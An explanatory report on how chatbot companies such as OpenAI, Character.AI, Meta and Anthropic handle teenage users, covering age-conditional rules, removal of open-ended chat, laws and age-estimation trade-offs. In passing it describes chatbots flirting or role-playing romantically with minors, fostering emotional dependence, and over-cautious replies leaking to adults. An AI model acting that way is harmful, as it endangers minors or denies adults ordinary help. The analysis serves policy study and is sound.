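Teenagers who share models with adults may not all use the same one. In August, OpenAI gave people on its free and cheapest plans a different default model from the one it gave Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI has to train the teen rules into each model, test them there, and do both again when it replaces that model.

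Meta described a similar approach in 2025. It said it would train its chat models to avoid sexual flirtation and descriptions of self-harm in conversations with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website. It would also stop minors from using custom chatbots that other users had designed for sexual role-play, and it called these measures temporary. Training existing models to behave differently with minors sounds like an age-conditional policy, but as with OpenAI, the wording doesn't rule out a separate copy of the model for teenagers.

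### How one group's rules reach the other

When one model serves two age groups, training it on one group's rules can change its replies to the other, which is called leakage. If teen caution leaks to adults, the chatbot may suggest that a 50-year-old asking about wine speak to a trusted adult. If adult permissiveness leaks to teenagers, it may role-play as a 14-year-old's boyfriend even though its input marks the user as under 18. The second error is usually worse, but the first may frustrate adults, and a company may respond by weakening the teen rules.

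Leakage can happen when the model learns the wrong cue. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right replies in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Suppose most of the teenage training examples mention school and most of the adult ones mention work. The model could score well by becoming cautious whenever school comes up. After launch, a 40-year-old teacher would get answers meant for teenagers, while a 16-year-old talking about her job in a café would get answers meant for adults.

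Matched pairs help to prevent this, but no developer can write them for every subject, so the model has to generalise from the subjects covered in training. A rule that works for alcohol and diet pills may fail for an online challenge that appears after training.

A model that reasons before it answers might catch some of these mistakes by working out which rules apply. But OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August models at their lowest reasoning settings, because most ChatGPT use happens at those settings. So for most teenagers, the model has to apply the right rules for their age with little reasoning.

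OpenAI's August results contain some evidence that the age condition works. On general tests of sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol got a not_unsafe score (the share of replies that don't break the relevant policy) of 0.914, down from 0.970 for the model it replaced. It also did worse on gore, but it scored slightly higher than the older model on the U18 tests for both topics. If Sol ignored the age condition, it should have been more permissive in both sets of tests. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two sets apply different policies and OpenAI found no statistically significant changes in the U18 scores.

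Less evidence exists on whether caution trained for teens also affects responses to adults. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats, so the new teen training doesn't seem to have made the model more cautious overall. It could still have made Astra too cautious about one subject, such as romance, and an average over many subjects would hide that.

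A more direct test would be to send the same requests to the same model with the under-18 condition on and off. If the replies to a romantic role-play request barely changed, the model would be applying teen rules to adults or adult rules to teens. OpenAI could run this test easily, but outside researchers can't reproduce it exactly through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models, because only OpenAI can send system messages. They can compare teen and adult accounts in ChatGPT, but those accounts also have different filters and features, which could explain some of the differences in replies.

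Some leakage between the groups is useful. If examples of distressed teenagers teach a model to notice indirect references to suicide, adults benefit too. A company should try to stop leakage only where it wants the two groups to get different answers.

### Other models with switchable rules

OpenAI has also trained Astra to be stricter with some users for reasons unrelated to age. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company can make the model refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A dual-use request could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, someone asking about a security flaw might want to fix it or exploit it.

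OpenAI's handling of security requests closely resembles an age-conditional policy, because the service judges the user and the model then applies a stricter threshold to the same request. It shows that OpenAI builds rules of this kind into its flagship model. OpenAI doesn't say whether the teen rules use the same mechanism. Such rules may be easier to apply to security than to romance, because a request for working attack code is fairly easy to recognise, while a friendly conversation can become romantic without any single message that clearly breaks the rules.

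OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models go further by classifying content under a written policy that the developer supplies, instead of a fixed set of rules. The developer gives the model the policy along with a message, a reply or a whole chat, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. The developer can change the policy whenever necessary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. A company could use one policy for adults and another for teenagers without retraining the model.

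But a classifier only has to label a text correctly, while a chatbot has to follow the policy and still write something useful, often for a user who is pushing for a different answer. Good results from a classifier that can switch rules would therefore be weak evidence that a chatbot can do so equally well.

### Developers who receive no age signal

OpenAI introduced its age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans. A company that builds its own app through the API has to find out its users' ages itself, and the model can't do this for it. According to the Model Spec, the model can't even determine whether an API conversation has an end user separate from the developer.

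If the company does know that a user is 15, it can put teen rules in a developer message, which outranks anything the user types. It can't send the system-level signal that OpenAI uses, and it is unclear whether stating the user's age in a developer message has the same effect on the model. The company should test this before promising parents that its app has the same protections as ChatGPT.

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI released a set of teen policies for these developers, which it describes in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The policies are prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, and they cover six subjects:

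- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent role-play
- age-restricted goods and services.

They can also work with other companies' models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*.

To use OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, a developer chooses a policy and sends it to the classifier together with the text to check. The classifier returns one of the policy's labels, and the developer decides what the app should do with each label, such as block a reply or send it to a human reviewer. Each policy comes with test examples. OpenAI advises developers to run these before releasing any change to the policy's wording, because an edit that fixes one mistake can cause others.

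The policies are system-level safeguards, so they don't improve the chatbot's own replies. If the classifier blocks a romantic reply to a teenager, the app still has to show something in its place. A blank screen or a stock warning would be much like the bare refusal in the earlier example. A developer can do better by adding teen rules to the chatbot's instructions and using the classifier to catch replies that break them.

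OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and acknowledges that they don't include all of its internal rules. None of the six deals specifically with suicide or emotional dependence, although both are important in OpenAI's approach to teenagers on ChatGPT. Everyone.ai, an organisation that advised OpenAI on the release, has written a separate policy on exclusivity and overreliance. Dependence is difficult to catch with a content filter because each message can look harmless, even if a teenager has talked to the chatbot every night for a month. A developer who uses all six policies still has to decide how the app should respond to signs of dependence and to teenagers who say they want to die.

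## Removing open-ended chat for minors

A company that removes open-ended chat for minors no longer has to decide how its chatbot should answer a teenager who talks to it every night. But the teenager loses whatever was good about those conversations. Character.AI made this change across its whole platform in less than four weeks.

### The phase-out at Character.AI

During the phase-out, from October 29 to November 25, 2025, Character.AI set a daily limit for under-18s that started at two hours and shrank over time. It also promised new age checks to place users in the correct age group, according to Fortune (2025).

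The first limit, two hours a day, was probably mild. *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (Infobae, 2026) reports that a group of US states told a bankruptcy court in November 2026 that Character.AI's active users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the platform. If teenagers' use in 2025 was similar, the limit was about equal to their average daily use. A few very heavy users usually raise an average, so most teenagers may already have been under the limit. The states' figure is only a rough guide because it covers all users a year after the removal.

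Reports differ on the cut-off date. Character.AI began removing chat on November 24, in the US before other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* reports that the removal was complete by November 25. The eSafety Commissioner also gives November 25, but still lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers. The limit could be left over from the phase-out, or it could apply to the remaining features. A tester could check by using a teen account for more than two hours.

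Character.AI told Fortune that teenagers would still be able to make videos, stories and streams with its characters. It already had tools for some of this. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* describes AvatarFX, which turns images into animated videos, and Streams, in which two characters interact. Users could share what they made on a social feed. With these tools, a teenager directs or watches the characters instead of confiding in one.

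The company apologised to its under-18 users and acknowledged that most of them used the product creatively and within its content rules, so it knew the removal would take chat away from many teenagers who had followed the rules.

### How Stories limits what a teenager can enter

Stories, which Character.AI launched as it ended open-ended chat for minors, replaces most typing with choices. The user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or lets the system generate one. The AI tells the story and pauses for the user to decide what happens next. According to Engadget, the company promised frequent choices, and users can replay a story to get a different outcome. CCStartup's *Character.AI debuts choose-your-own-adventure Stories for teens amid ongoing scrutiny* (2025) quotes the company's description of Stories as a "structured, visual, multi-path format".

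In a chat, the user adds new text at every turn and the model continues from it, so over 50 turns a teenager has 50 chances to push the scene a little further. If the choices in Stories come from a fixed menu, the teenager writes at most one passage, at the start, and after that can only pick from the menu. A story with three options at each of ten points has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes, which is too many for anyone to read, but the service can check each option before displaying it.

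The premise is the exception, because a teenager could write, "Kai is my boyfriend and he's the only person who understands me," and the model would have to build a story on that or decline. Strictly screening one short premise is easier than screening every message in a long chat, because a user whose premise is wrongly rejected loses a few seconds and isn't interrupted mid-conversation.

The model still writes the rest of the story. A teenager who only picks from menus could meet a character who starves herself or a boyfriend who reads his girlfriend's messages, and the story could present either as admirable. Stories therefore still needs a cautious model, good classifiers or both. Character.AI also said Stories would not reuse sensitive content from old chats, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025). Otherwise, a role-play from before the cut-off could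 shape a new story without the teenager typing anything.

Roth (2025) reported in *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats* that adults can use Stories too. The company therefore has to keep every story suitable for a 13-year-old or apply different rules by age within the feature. The second option would bring back an age-conditional policy on a smaller scale, and testers would need to use teen accounts.

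Dependence is less likely in Stories but still possible. A teenager could choose the same two characters every night and write a premise that continues from the night before. If the characters remember earlier stories, a long relationship could develop through menu choices, although the teenager would have much less room to confide in them.

### What removal prevents and what it leaves

Removing open-ended chat works best against harms that build up over many messages. A role-play can't gradually become sexual if the user can't steer it with new text, and a character can't respond to a teenager's account of a fight at home by suggesting that nobody else understands her. Character.AI's chatbots were also available at all hours and could start conversations, so a teenager who was trying to stop might still have received a message from one. Removing chat prevents this too, if the company also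 turns off the notifications.

But removing chat also takes away a way to detect that a teenager is in trouble. According to Infobae, the states' filing describes chats in which users disclosed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. A chatbot might respond badly to such a message, but a classifier could detect it and display a crisis line. Removing chat prevents both the bad reply and the crisis line. A company can partly make up for this by putting a link to crisis support where the chat used to be.

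Open-ended chat can also remain in other parts of a product. The eSafety Commissioner describes a group chat on Character.AI in which users can talk to other people and AI characters. If a teenager's account could still reach it, the teenager would still have open-ended chat. A tester should therefore try every text box in the product, including comments, character creation and search.

Minors who aren't identified as under 18 keep access to the full adult product. According to the states' filing, there are more than 21 million US accounts, and over 2.1 million of them were registered with an age under 18. The second figure excludes minors who claimed to be adults, so it can't show how many minors the removal missed. Removal also gives teenagers a new reason to lie about their age.

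These errors can affect teenagers long after a chat ends. On December 2, 2026, Character.AI announced that it had chosen a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, for its app, its models and its users' chat histories. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised that under-18 accounts and their data would not go to the buyer. But if Character.AI had misclassified a 15-year-old as an adult, her chats would presumably go to the buyer along with those from adult accounts.

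### Removing characters, chat or the whole service

Companies differ in how much they take away.

| Company | What it closed to minors | What minors can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (from November 2025) | Open-ended chat with characters | Stories, videos and other structured features |
| Meta (announced January 2026) | AI characters, until a revised version is ready | The general assistant, including open-ended chat |
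| Anthropic | Its own chatbot, Claude | Some products that other companies build on its models |

Meta's measure resembles Character.AI's but restricts teenagers much less. Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. The suspension covered users who gave a teenage birth date and those who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-recognition technology identified as minors. Meta planned to restore the characters with new parental controls. Its assistant stayed available to teenagers with what the company called age-appropriate protections.

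Meta therefore removed invented personalities but kept open-ended chat. This makes sense if the main danger comes from characters designed to act like friends or partners, but less sense if it comes from long private conversations, which teenagers can still have with an assistant. Teenagers can also ask the assistant to play a character, so the effectiveness of the removal depends on whether Meta's rules for minors allow the assistant to agree.

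Anthropic requires people who use Claude directly to be at least 18. It said in December 2025 that its classifiers flag users who say in chat that they are under 18, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. Other companies can offer products for minors that run on Anthropic's models if they add safeguards. A school that buys such a product has to judge that product, because the age rule for Claude's app doesn't protect the school's students.

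Full exclusion is the cheapest approach, because the company doesn't need to build or test anything for teenagers. But a minor who gets in will probably be treated as an adult. When a company is unsure of a user's age, it can move the account to a teen version if it has one. A company that excludes minors has to close the account or leave it open, and it may hesitate to lock out a paying adult on weak evidence.

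Character.AI may soon go from restricting its existing teenage users to excluding them entirely. If the court approves the sale, which the company expects to complete around December 31, 2026, their accounts will not transfer to the new owner. The company's announcement doesn't cover whether teenagers will be able to open new accounts. Parents who were comfortable with Stories may want to find out, because the product's rules for minors could change with its owner.

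### The case for removal

The main argument for removal is that filters and safer models control what a chatbot writes in each reply, but a teenager could come to prefer its company to other people's even if every reply were acceptable. SiliconANGLE reported that Character.AI gave this concern as one of its reasons for the removal.

Karandeep Anand, then the company's chief executive, called removal "the right thing to do" while the long-term effects on teenagers remained unclear, according to CCStartup. He also pointed to OpenAI's acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable. This argument from caution rests on a belief that the worst outcomes are bad enough to justify taking chat away from everyone under 18, even without proof that it harms most teenagers. People who see large benefits in these chats will require worse harms to justify removal.

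Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use Character.AI. It describes adolescence as a time of identity exploration, social comparison and emotional upheaval, which could make an always-agreeable companion more influential than it would be for an adult. It also accepts that creating stories and poems with characters could encourage imagination and free expression. Character.AI's Stories feature is meant to keep that benefit while removing the companion, so it fits this view better than closing the whole service would.

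It is also easier to check that chat has been removed than that a model is safer. A parent or regulator can open a teen account and see within minutes whether it has a chat box. To check a claim that a model rarely flirts with teenagers, they would need thousands of test conversations and a clear definition of flirting. A company that removes chat can still misjudge users' ages or leave another route to chat open.

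Some critics welcomed the decision but doubted that Character.AI would carry it out well. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project called it a "good first step" that lacked detail, and another critic argued that age verification means little if the company doesn't explain how it will work. Character.AI had given itself less than a month to get age verification working.

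### What teenagers lose and where they might go

The best evidence of what teenagers lost comes from a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. Its researchers write in Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* that they followed Character.AI's official community on the chat platform Discord between July 2024 and March 2025 and analysed 2,236 posts by users aged 13 to 17. Of these users, 59% had created their own characters.

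The researchers identified three purposes, which they call restoration, exploration and transformation. Restoration included venting and gentle role-play with "comfort bots". In one case a favourite book character consoled a user during her period, and in another a comics character gave a pep talk before a maths test. Exploration included building fictional worlds, and one teenager wrote a saga as long as three books by interacting with characters.

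The researchers conclude that the removal also ended creative and playful uses. Their evidence shows that these uses existed, but not how common they were. Teenagers who join a product's official community are likely to be enthusiasts, and those who felt trapped or ashamed may not have posted there. The article also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 12% of US teenagers used AI for emotional support or advice, compared with 54% for homework. This suggests support is a minority use of AI in general, but the share could be much higher on a platform built around characters.

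Stories can replace some of the fiction writing but is a poor substitute for a comfort bot, because a teenager who wants to talk about her own day needs to type her own words. She also had at most 27 days' notice before the cut-off. Lowering the daily limit gave heavy users some time to adjust. A longer phase-out would have been gentler but would have prolonged the conversations the company wanted to end.

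The objection about displacement is that teenagers will move to less protected services. OpenAI uses a version of it to defend offering teenagers a chatbot at all. A simple calculation shows what it depends on. Let h₁ be the average harm per teenager from chat on the original service, h₂ the average harm on the service they move to, and s the share who move. If the others stop chatting, removal reduces total harm when:

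s × h₂ < h₁

If the other service is twice as harmful, removal reduces total harm as long as fewer than half of the teenagers move to it. If 30% move, total harm is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 of its previous level, a fall of 40%.

This calculation assumes that the teenagers who move are typical, but the most dependent ones probably have the strongest reason to look for a replacement. Suppose the 30% who move had suffered 80% of the original harm. If moving doubles the harm to each of them, removal raises the total to 160% of its original level (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). So it is more important to know what happens to the heaviest users than how many teenagers leave.

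Supporters of removal can reasonably argue that a teenager can't take her characters and chat history to another service, which makes it harder to resume the same relationship there, and that some teenagers will lose interest. They can also argue that if every company kept a risky feature because others offered it, none would remove it. Anand hoped that Character.AI's decision would encourage other companies to follow. If they did, teenagers would have fewer alternatives, although some would still find small or foreign services that offered minors open-ended chat.

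Usage figures don't settle the question. Character.AI had about 20 million users when it announced the removal and about 12 million active users in October 2026, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. About 2 million of the original users were under 18, so even if all of them left, they would account for only a quarter of the fall. The two figures may also be based on different ways of counting users, and neither shows where people went. The CHI study can't show this either, because the researchers collected its posts before the removal.

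To test for displacement, researchers could follow 16- and 17-year-olds who used Character.AI before November 2025 and a comparison group of 18- and 19-year-olds who kept access. If the younger group's use of other companion apps rose more after the cut-off, displacement would be the likely reason. The researchers would also need to measure sleep, mood and time with friends, since a teenager could switch to another app and still be better off if she used it much less.

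Character.AI's bankruptcy also shouldn't be attributed to its removal of teen chat. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Mint reports that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, partly because of computing costs. Losing teenage subscribers may have reduced its income, but their chats also cost money to run.

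### What laws and bills require

A law can reduce the movement of minors from one service to another by applying the same rule to every service in its territory. Only some of the main measures require removing open-ended chat for minors.

| Measure | Removal of chat for minors | Safeguards | Age checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, as signed in October 2025 | No | Yes | No general requirement |
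| The federal GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025 | Yes, for AI companions | Yes | Yes, for all chatbot users |
| Australia's online safety codes, registered in September 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, for services at high risk of producing restricted content |

SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must have a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI and, during continuing conversations, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

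All three designs could satisfy these rules. The law may still apply to a company that removes chat. SB 243 exempts some video game characters, but only if they stick to the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. A feature like Stories might qualify if its characters stay within narrow limits, but a story about a suicidal friend could make the exemption harder to claim.

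California also considered a much stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conduct, among other harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, partly because he thought it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products. No developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce a forbidden reply, so under a strict reading of the bill, removing open-ended chat for minors could have been the only safe choice.

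Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced the GUARD Act the day before Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for minors. As introduced, the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify the age of everyone with a chatbot account. A birth date typed by the user would not be enough. The ban covers chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, so teenagers could still use a general assistant that falls outside that definition. The ban is closer to Meta's separation of characters from its assistant than to a ban on all open-ended chat. Companies should check for amendments before planning around the bill. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

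Australia's codes, which took effect for AI chatbots in March 2026, aim to keep sexual material and content that promotes self-harm, suicide or disordered eating away from children. A service at high risk of producing such material must check users' ages before allowing access to it. A teenager may still have a long conversation with a chatbot that avoids those subjects, so the codes do little about the concern that led Character.AI to remove open-ended chat for minors.

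Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes blanket bans. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), she argues that many bills copy age checks, content restrictions and bans that have worked poorly for social media, and that these bills could cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls can work without a general age check if a parent sets up the account, but they do little if a teenager's parents don't know about the account.

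US states had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to Ambrose, who warns that companies could face rules that differ from state to state. Further chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026). Character.AI's new owner would have to comply with them almost as soon as it took over the platform.

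## When a user's age is judged wrongly

All three designs depend on the service's estimate of a user's age, and a law that requires age checks can't make them accurate. Any service will have some missed minors (users under 18 treated as adults) and some misrouted adults (adults treated as minors). A company can reduce either error by moving the cut-off between the two groups, but this increases the other. To reduce both, it needs better evidence about its users, who must give up some privacy to provide it.

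### Four kinds of evidence about age

The easiest evidence to collect is the birth date that a user types at sign-up. In undated guidance, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says that Character.AI has no other check and warns that users can easily enter a fake date. Common Sense Media found the age gates on AI companions easy to get round. Character.AI's block on second attempts at the age question could only stop children who told the truth the first time. A stated age under 18 is more reliable, because few adults have a reason to claim to be minors. A service can therefore safely apply teen rules to almost anyone who gives one.

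Specialists usually call age prediction "age inference", and Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* applies the term to OpenAI's system. Australia tested such tools in its Age Assurance Technology Trial, and *Part E* of the trial's report lists possible clues, including school year, email metadata and patterns of device use. A developer would typically train the system on accounts whose users' ages are known. The system then estimates the probability that each other account belongs to a minor, and the developer chooses the probability above which the teen rules apply. A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old student may use a chatbot in almost the same way, so errors are especially likely around age 18.

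OpenAI's public descriptions of its system don't include an error rate. The best available figure is second-hand, from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-18 users a week, so that rate would mean 12 million missed minors if it applied to all of them. It may not, because teenagers who give their real age at sign-up get the teen protections automatically. The Decoder also doesn't give the share of adults whom the system mistook for minors. Both rates are needed to judge the system, because any system can miss few minors if it treats most people as minors.

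Facial age estimation uses a photo or video to judge how old someone looks. The US standards agency NIST tests this software, including in a scenario called Challenge 25, named after the shop rule that anyone who looks under 25 must prove their age. NIST counts a false positive when the software judges someone below the age threshold to have reached it. On a chatbot service, this error could lead to a minor being treated as an adult. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that software from the company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate in one NIST update, at 0.017 with a margin of 0.010 either way. Biometric Update reported rates from 0.047 to 0.353 in NIST's first results, in 2024, so the risk of this error can depend heavily on the vendor.

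These rates would be higher with a threshold of 18, because far more 16-year-olds look 18 than look 25. A threshold of 25 makes it harder for minors to pass, but many adults in their early twenties then have to prove their age another way. Biometric Update reported that the Australian trial found a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, where estimates are less certain. With a limit of 18, that zone runs from about 15 to 21 and includes three of the five years from 13 to 17.

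An ID check uses an exact birth date, so most errors come from forged or borrowed documents. Matching the photo on the document to a live selfie makes a borrowed document harder to use. Persona's *Verifying Age*, from the company that runs checks for both OpenAI and Character.AI, acknowledges that no single technology is accurate for everyone. It recommends starting with an easy method, such as a selfie, and asking for ID only when necessary. *Part F* of the Australian trial's report also covers how several steps can reduce errors. But if only people who fail the first step go on to the second, the second step mainly helps adults who were wrongly judged to be minors, and it can't catch a minor who has already passed.

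### How OpenAI and Character.AI check

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026, and planned to bring it to the EU within weeks, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The system considered how long the account had existed, the user's stated age, the times of day when the user was active, and patterns of use. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about.

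If its age prediction changes, OpenAI may move an account into the teen version of ChatGPT long after sign-up, even when the owner gave an adult birth date. The account stays active, and the owner receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona then asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the owner is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account.

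Later age predictions don't override a selfie check, so the system can't keep flagging the same adult, but a mistaken approval is also hard to reverse. If a 15-year-old persuades her older brother to take the selfie, no later prediction will move her account back.

In January, OpenAI promised users placed in the wrong age group that they would "always" have a quick way to confirm their age. According to its help page, however, adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but others have to check whether the option is available for their account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had tagged some adults as teenagers, and that some users objected to giving up privacy to prove their age.

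The best public test of whether the system identifies teenagers comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media. Fowler (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers sent about 1,000 messages from adult accounts over a week. They mentioned starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said several times that they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version.

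Fowler doesn't give the number of accounts, but even if there were only two, a system that caught 88% of minors within a week would miss both only about 1.4% of the time (0.12²). So detection may take longer than a week, or it may work much worse than the Journal's figure suggests. The accounts may also have differed from real teenagers' accounts in other ways. Adults testing a chatbot at work, for example, may be active when teenagers are at school. A better test would follow real teenagers' accounts for several months, with their parents' consent.

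Age prediction also has little information to use when someone uses ChatGPT without logging in. A teenager who dislikes the teen version may only need to log out to avoid it. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or who gave a false age.

Character.AI introduced similar checks when it removed open-ended chat for minors. It first analyses login information, activity on the platform and data from third parties. Users flagged as under 18 can appeal with a selfie, and Persona asks for ID only if the selfie fails, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). On November 25, 2025, the deadline for the removal, the checks were still limited to the US, and not all American users had seen them. Users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand reported no interruptions. Where the checks hadn't arrived, the removal presumably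 depended on stated age, so a minor who had claimed to be an adult could probably keep chatting.

### When to default to the teen rules

OpenAI's default to the under-18 experience also covers users about whom it has incomplete information, and its reach depends on how much doubt triggers it. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a minor, M the harm from treating a minor as an adult, and A the harm from treating an adult as a minor. Treating the account as a minor's causes less expected harm when:

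p × M > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + M)

If treating a minor as an adult does nine times as much harm as treating an adult as a minor, the service should apply the teen rules once the probability that a user is a minor exceeds 10%. Most of the accounts just above that threshold will belong to adults, but the policy still makes sense if the teen rules take little away from them.

A quick appeal reduces A, the harm of treating an adult as a minor, and justifies an even lower threshold. Removing open-ended chat increases A because a misrouted adult loses the main feature. If A triples and M, the harm of missing a minor, stays the same, the threshold rises to 25%. A company that removes chat for minors may therefore require stronger evidence before treating someone as a minor, and so miss more minors.

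Fowler's account suggests that OpenAI's default applies in fewer cases than its description implies. A user who has repeatedly written that she is 13 gives OpenAI good reason to doubt the adult birth date she entered. Perhaps the system gives a stated adult age a lot of weight, or perhaps it is slow to register what users write about their age. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the threshold and the share of adults it wrongly treats as minors.

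### A worked comparison

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and minors hold 10% of them, the share that SiliconANGLE reported for Character.AI. Its age signal detects 90% of the minors and misroutes 5% of the adults. These figures are illustrative and don't estimate the performance of any real service.

| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
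| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The service misses 10,000 minors and misroutes 45,000 adults. Although the system classifies 95% of adults correctly, adults make up a third of the group treated as minors because they outnumber minors nine to one. If the company lowered its threshold so that it detected 95% of minors but misrouted 15% of adults, it would find 5,000 more minors and misroute 90,000 more adults, or 18 adults for each extra minor.

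Appeals reduce the number of misrouted adults but can increase the number of missed minors. If 80% of the misrouted adults verify their age, only 9,000 stay in the teen group. But if 18,000 of the detected minors also try the selfie check and 5% pass, the service has 900 more missed minors, and under a rule like OpenAI's, it won't run age prediction on them again.

To compare the designs, suppose that over some period there are 5 harmful exchanges per 1,000 minors under adult rules, 1 per 1,000 under teen rules and none where the service has removed chat. Before any appeals, the totals are:

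- Teen rules: 10,000 missed minors at 5 per 1,000 make 50 harmful exchanges, and 90,000 detected minors at 1 per 1,000 make another 90, for a total of 140.
- Removal of chat: the missed minors account for the same 50, and the detected minors add none, for a total of 50.

"Teen rules" here can mean either a separate model tuned for teens or age-specific rules in one model. The two differ in the calculation only if one has a lower rate of harmful exchanges.

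Removing open-ended chat leads to far fewer harmful exchanges than teen rules if detection stays at 90%, but it gives minors a stronger reason to hide their age. If detection falls to 72%, the service misses 28,000 minors, who have 140 harmful exchanges at a rate of 5 per 1,000 minors. That equals the total under teen rules, and removal does worse if detection falls any further.

The break-even point follows from a short formula. Let a be the rate of harmful exchanges under adult rules, t the rate under teen rules, and d the share of minors that the service detects when it uses teen rules. Removal results in fewer harmful exchanges as long as the service still detects more than this share:

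d × (1 − t/a)

With the figures above, this is 0.9 × (1 − 1/5), or 72%. The next table varies only the adult rate, and its figures are also illustrative.

| Harmful exchanges per 1,000 minors under adult rules | Total with teen rules | Total with removal, 90% detected | Total with removal, 72% detected | Break-even detection with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 100 | 280 | 81% |
| 5 | 140 | 50 | 140 | 72% |
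| 2 | 110 | 20 | 56 | 45% |

As adult rules become safer, removal can still lead to fewer harmful exchanges than teen rules when more minors hide their age, because each missed minor is at less risk. With an adult rate of 2, this is true even if the service detects only half of the minors. If better training makes the teen rules safer by the same proportion as the adult rules, the ratio t/a doesn't change and the break-even point stays at 72%. If teen rules prevented every harmful exchange, removal would have no advantage, and any fall in detection would make it worse than teen rules.

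Allowing riskier content for adults could increase the harm to every minor mistaken for an adult, even if the age checks worked as well as before. It would also give teenagers another reason to try to get past those checks. OpenAI planned an Adult Mode with erotic text chats for ChatGPT but postponed it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Decoder. Members of the company's wellbeing advisory board had warned that minors would find ways past the protections.

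Safer adult rules can do as much for minors as better age checks. In the first example, halving the number of missed minors would cut the total under teen rules only from 140 to 120, because the newly detected minors would still face the teen rate. Halving the adult rate instead would cut it to 115. This wouldn't require anyone to show ID and might benefit adults too, although some may be annoyed by rules that protect 14-year-olds.

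The totals count only harmful exchanges on this service. Removal takes chat away from 90,000 detected minors, including those who used it to write stories, and from 45,000 adults misjudged as minors until they verify their age. A company that values these uses highly could reasonably choose teen rules even when removal has the lower total.

### What each error costs under each design

When a company runs a separate model for teenagers, a minor wrongly judged to be an adult talks to the adult model, which may have had no training for teenagers. To correct the error, the company has to send her messages to the teen model instead. If the switch happens partway through a conversation, the teen model also receives the adult model's earlier replies, and it might have to stop a romantic scene already in progress. An adult wrongly judged to be a minor gets a stricter model, which may also be less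 capable if the company has been slow to update it.

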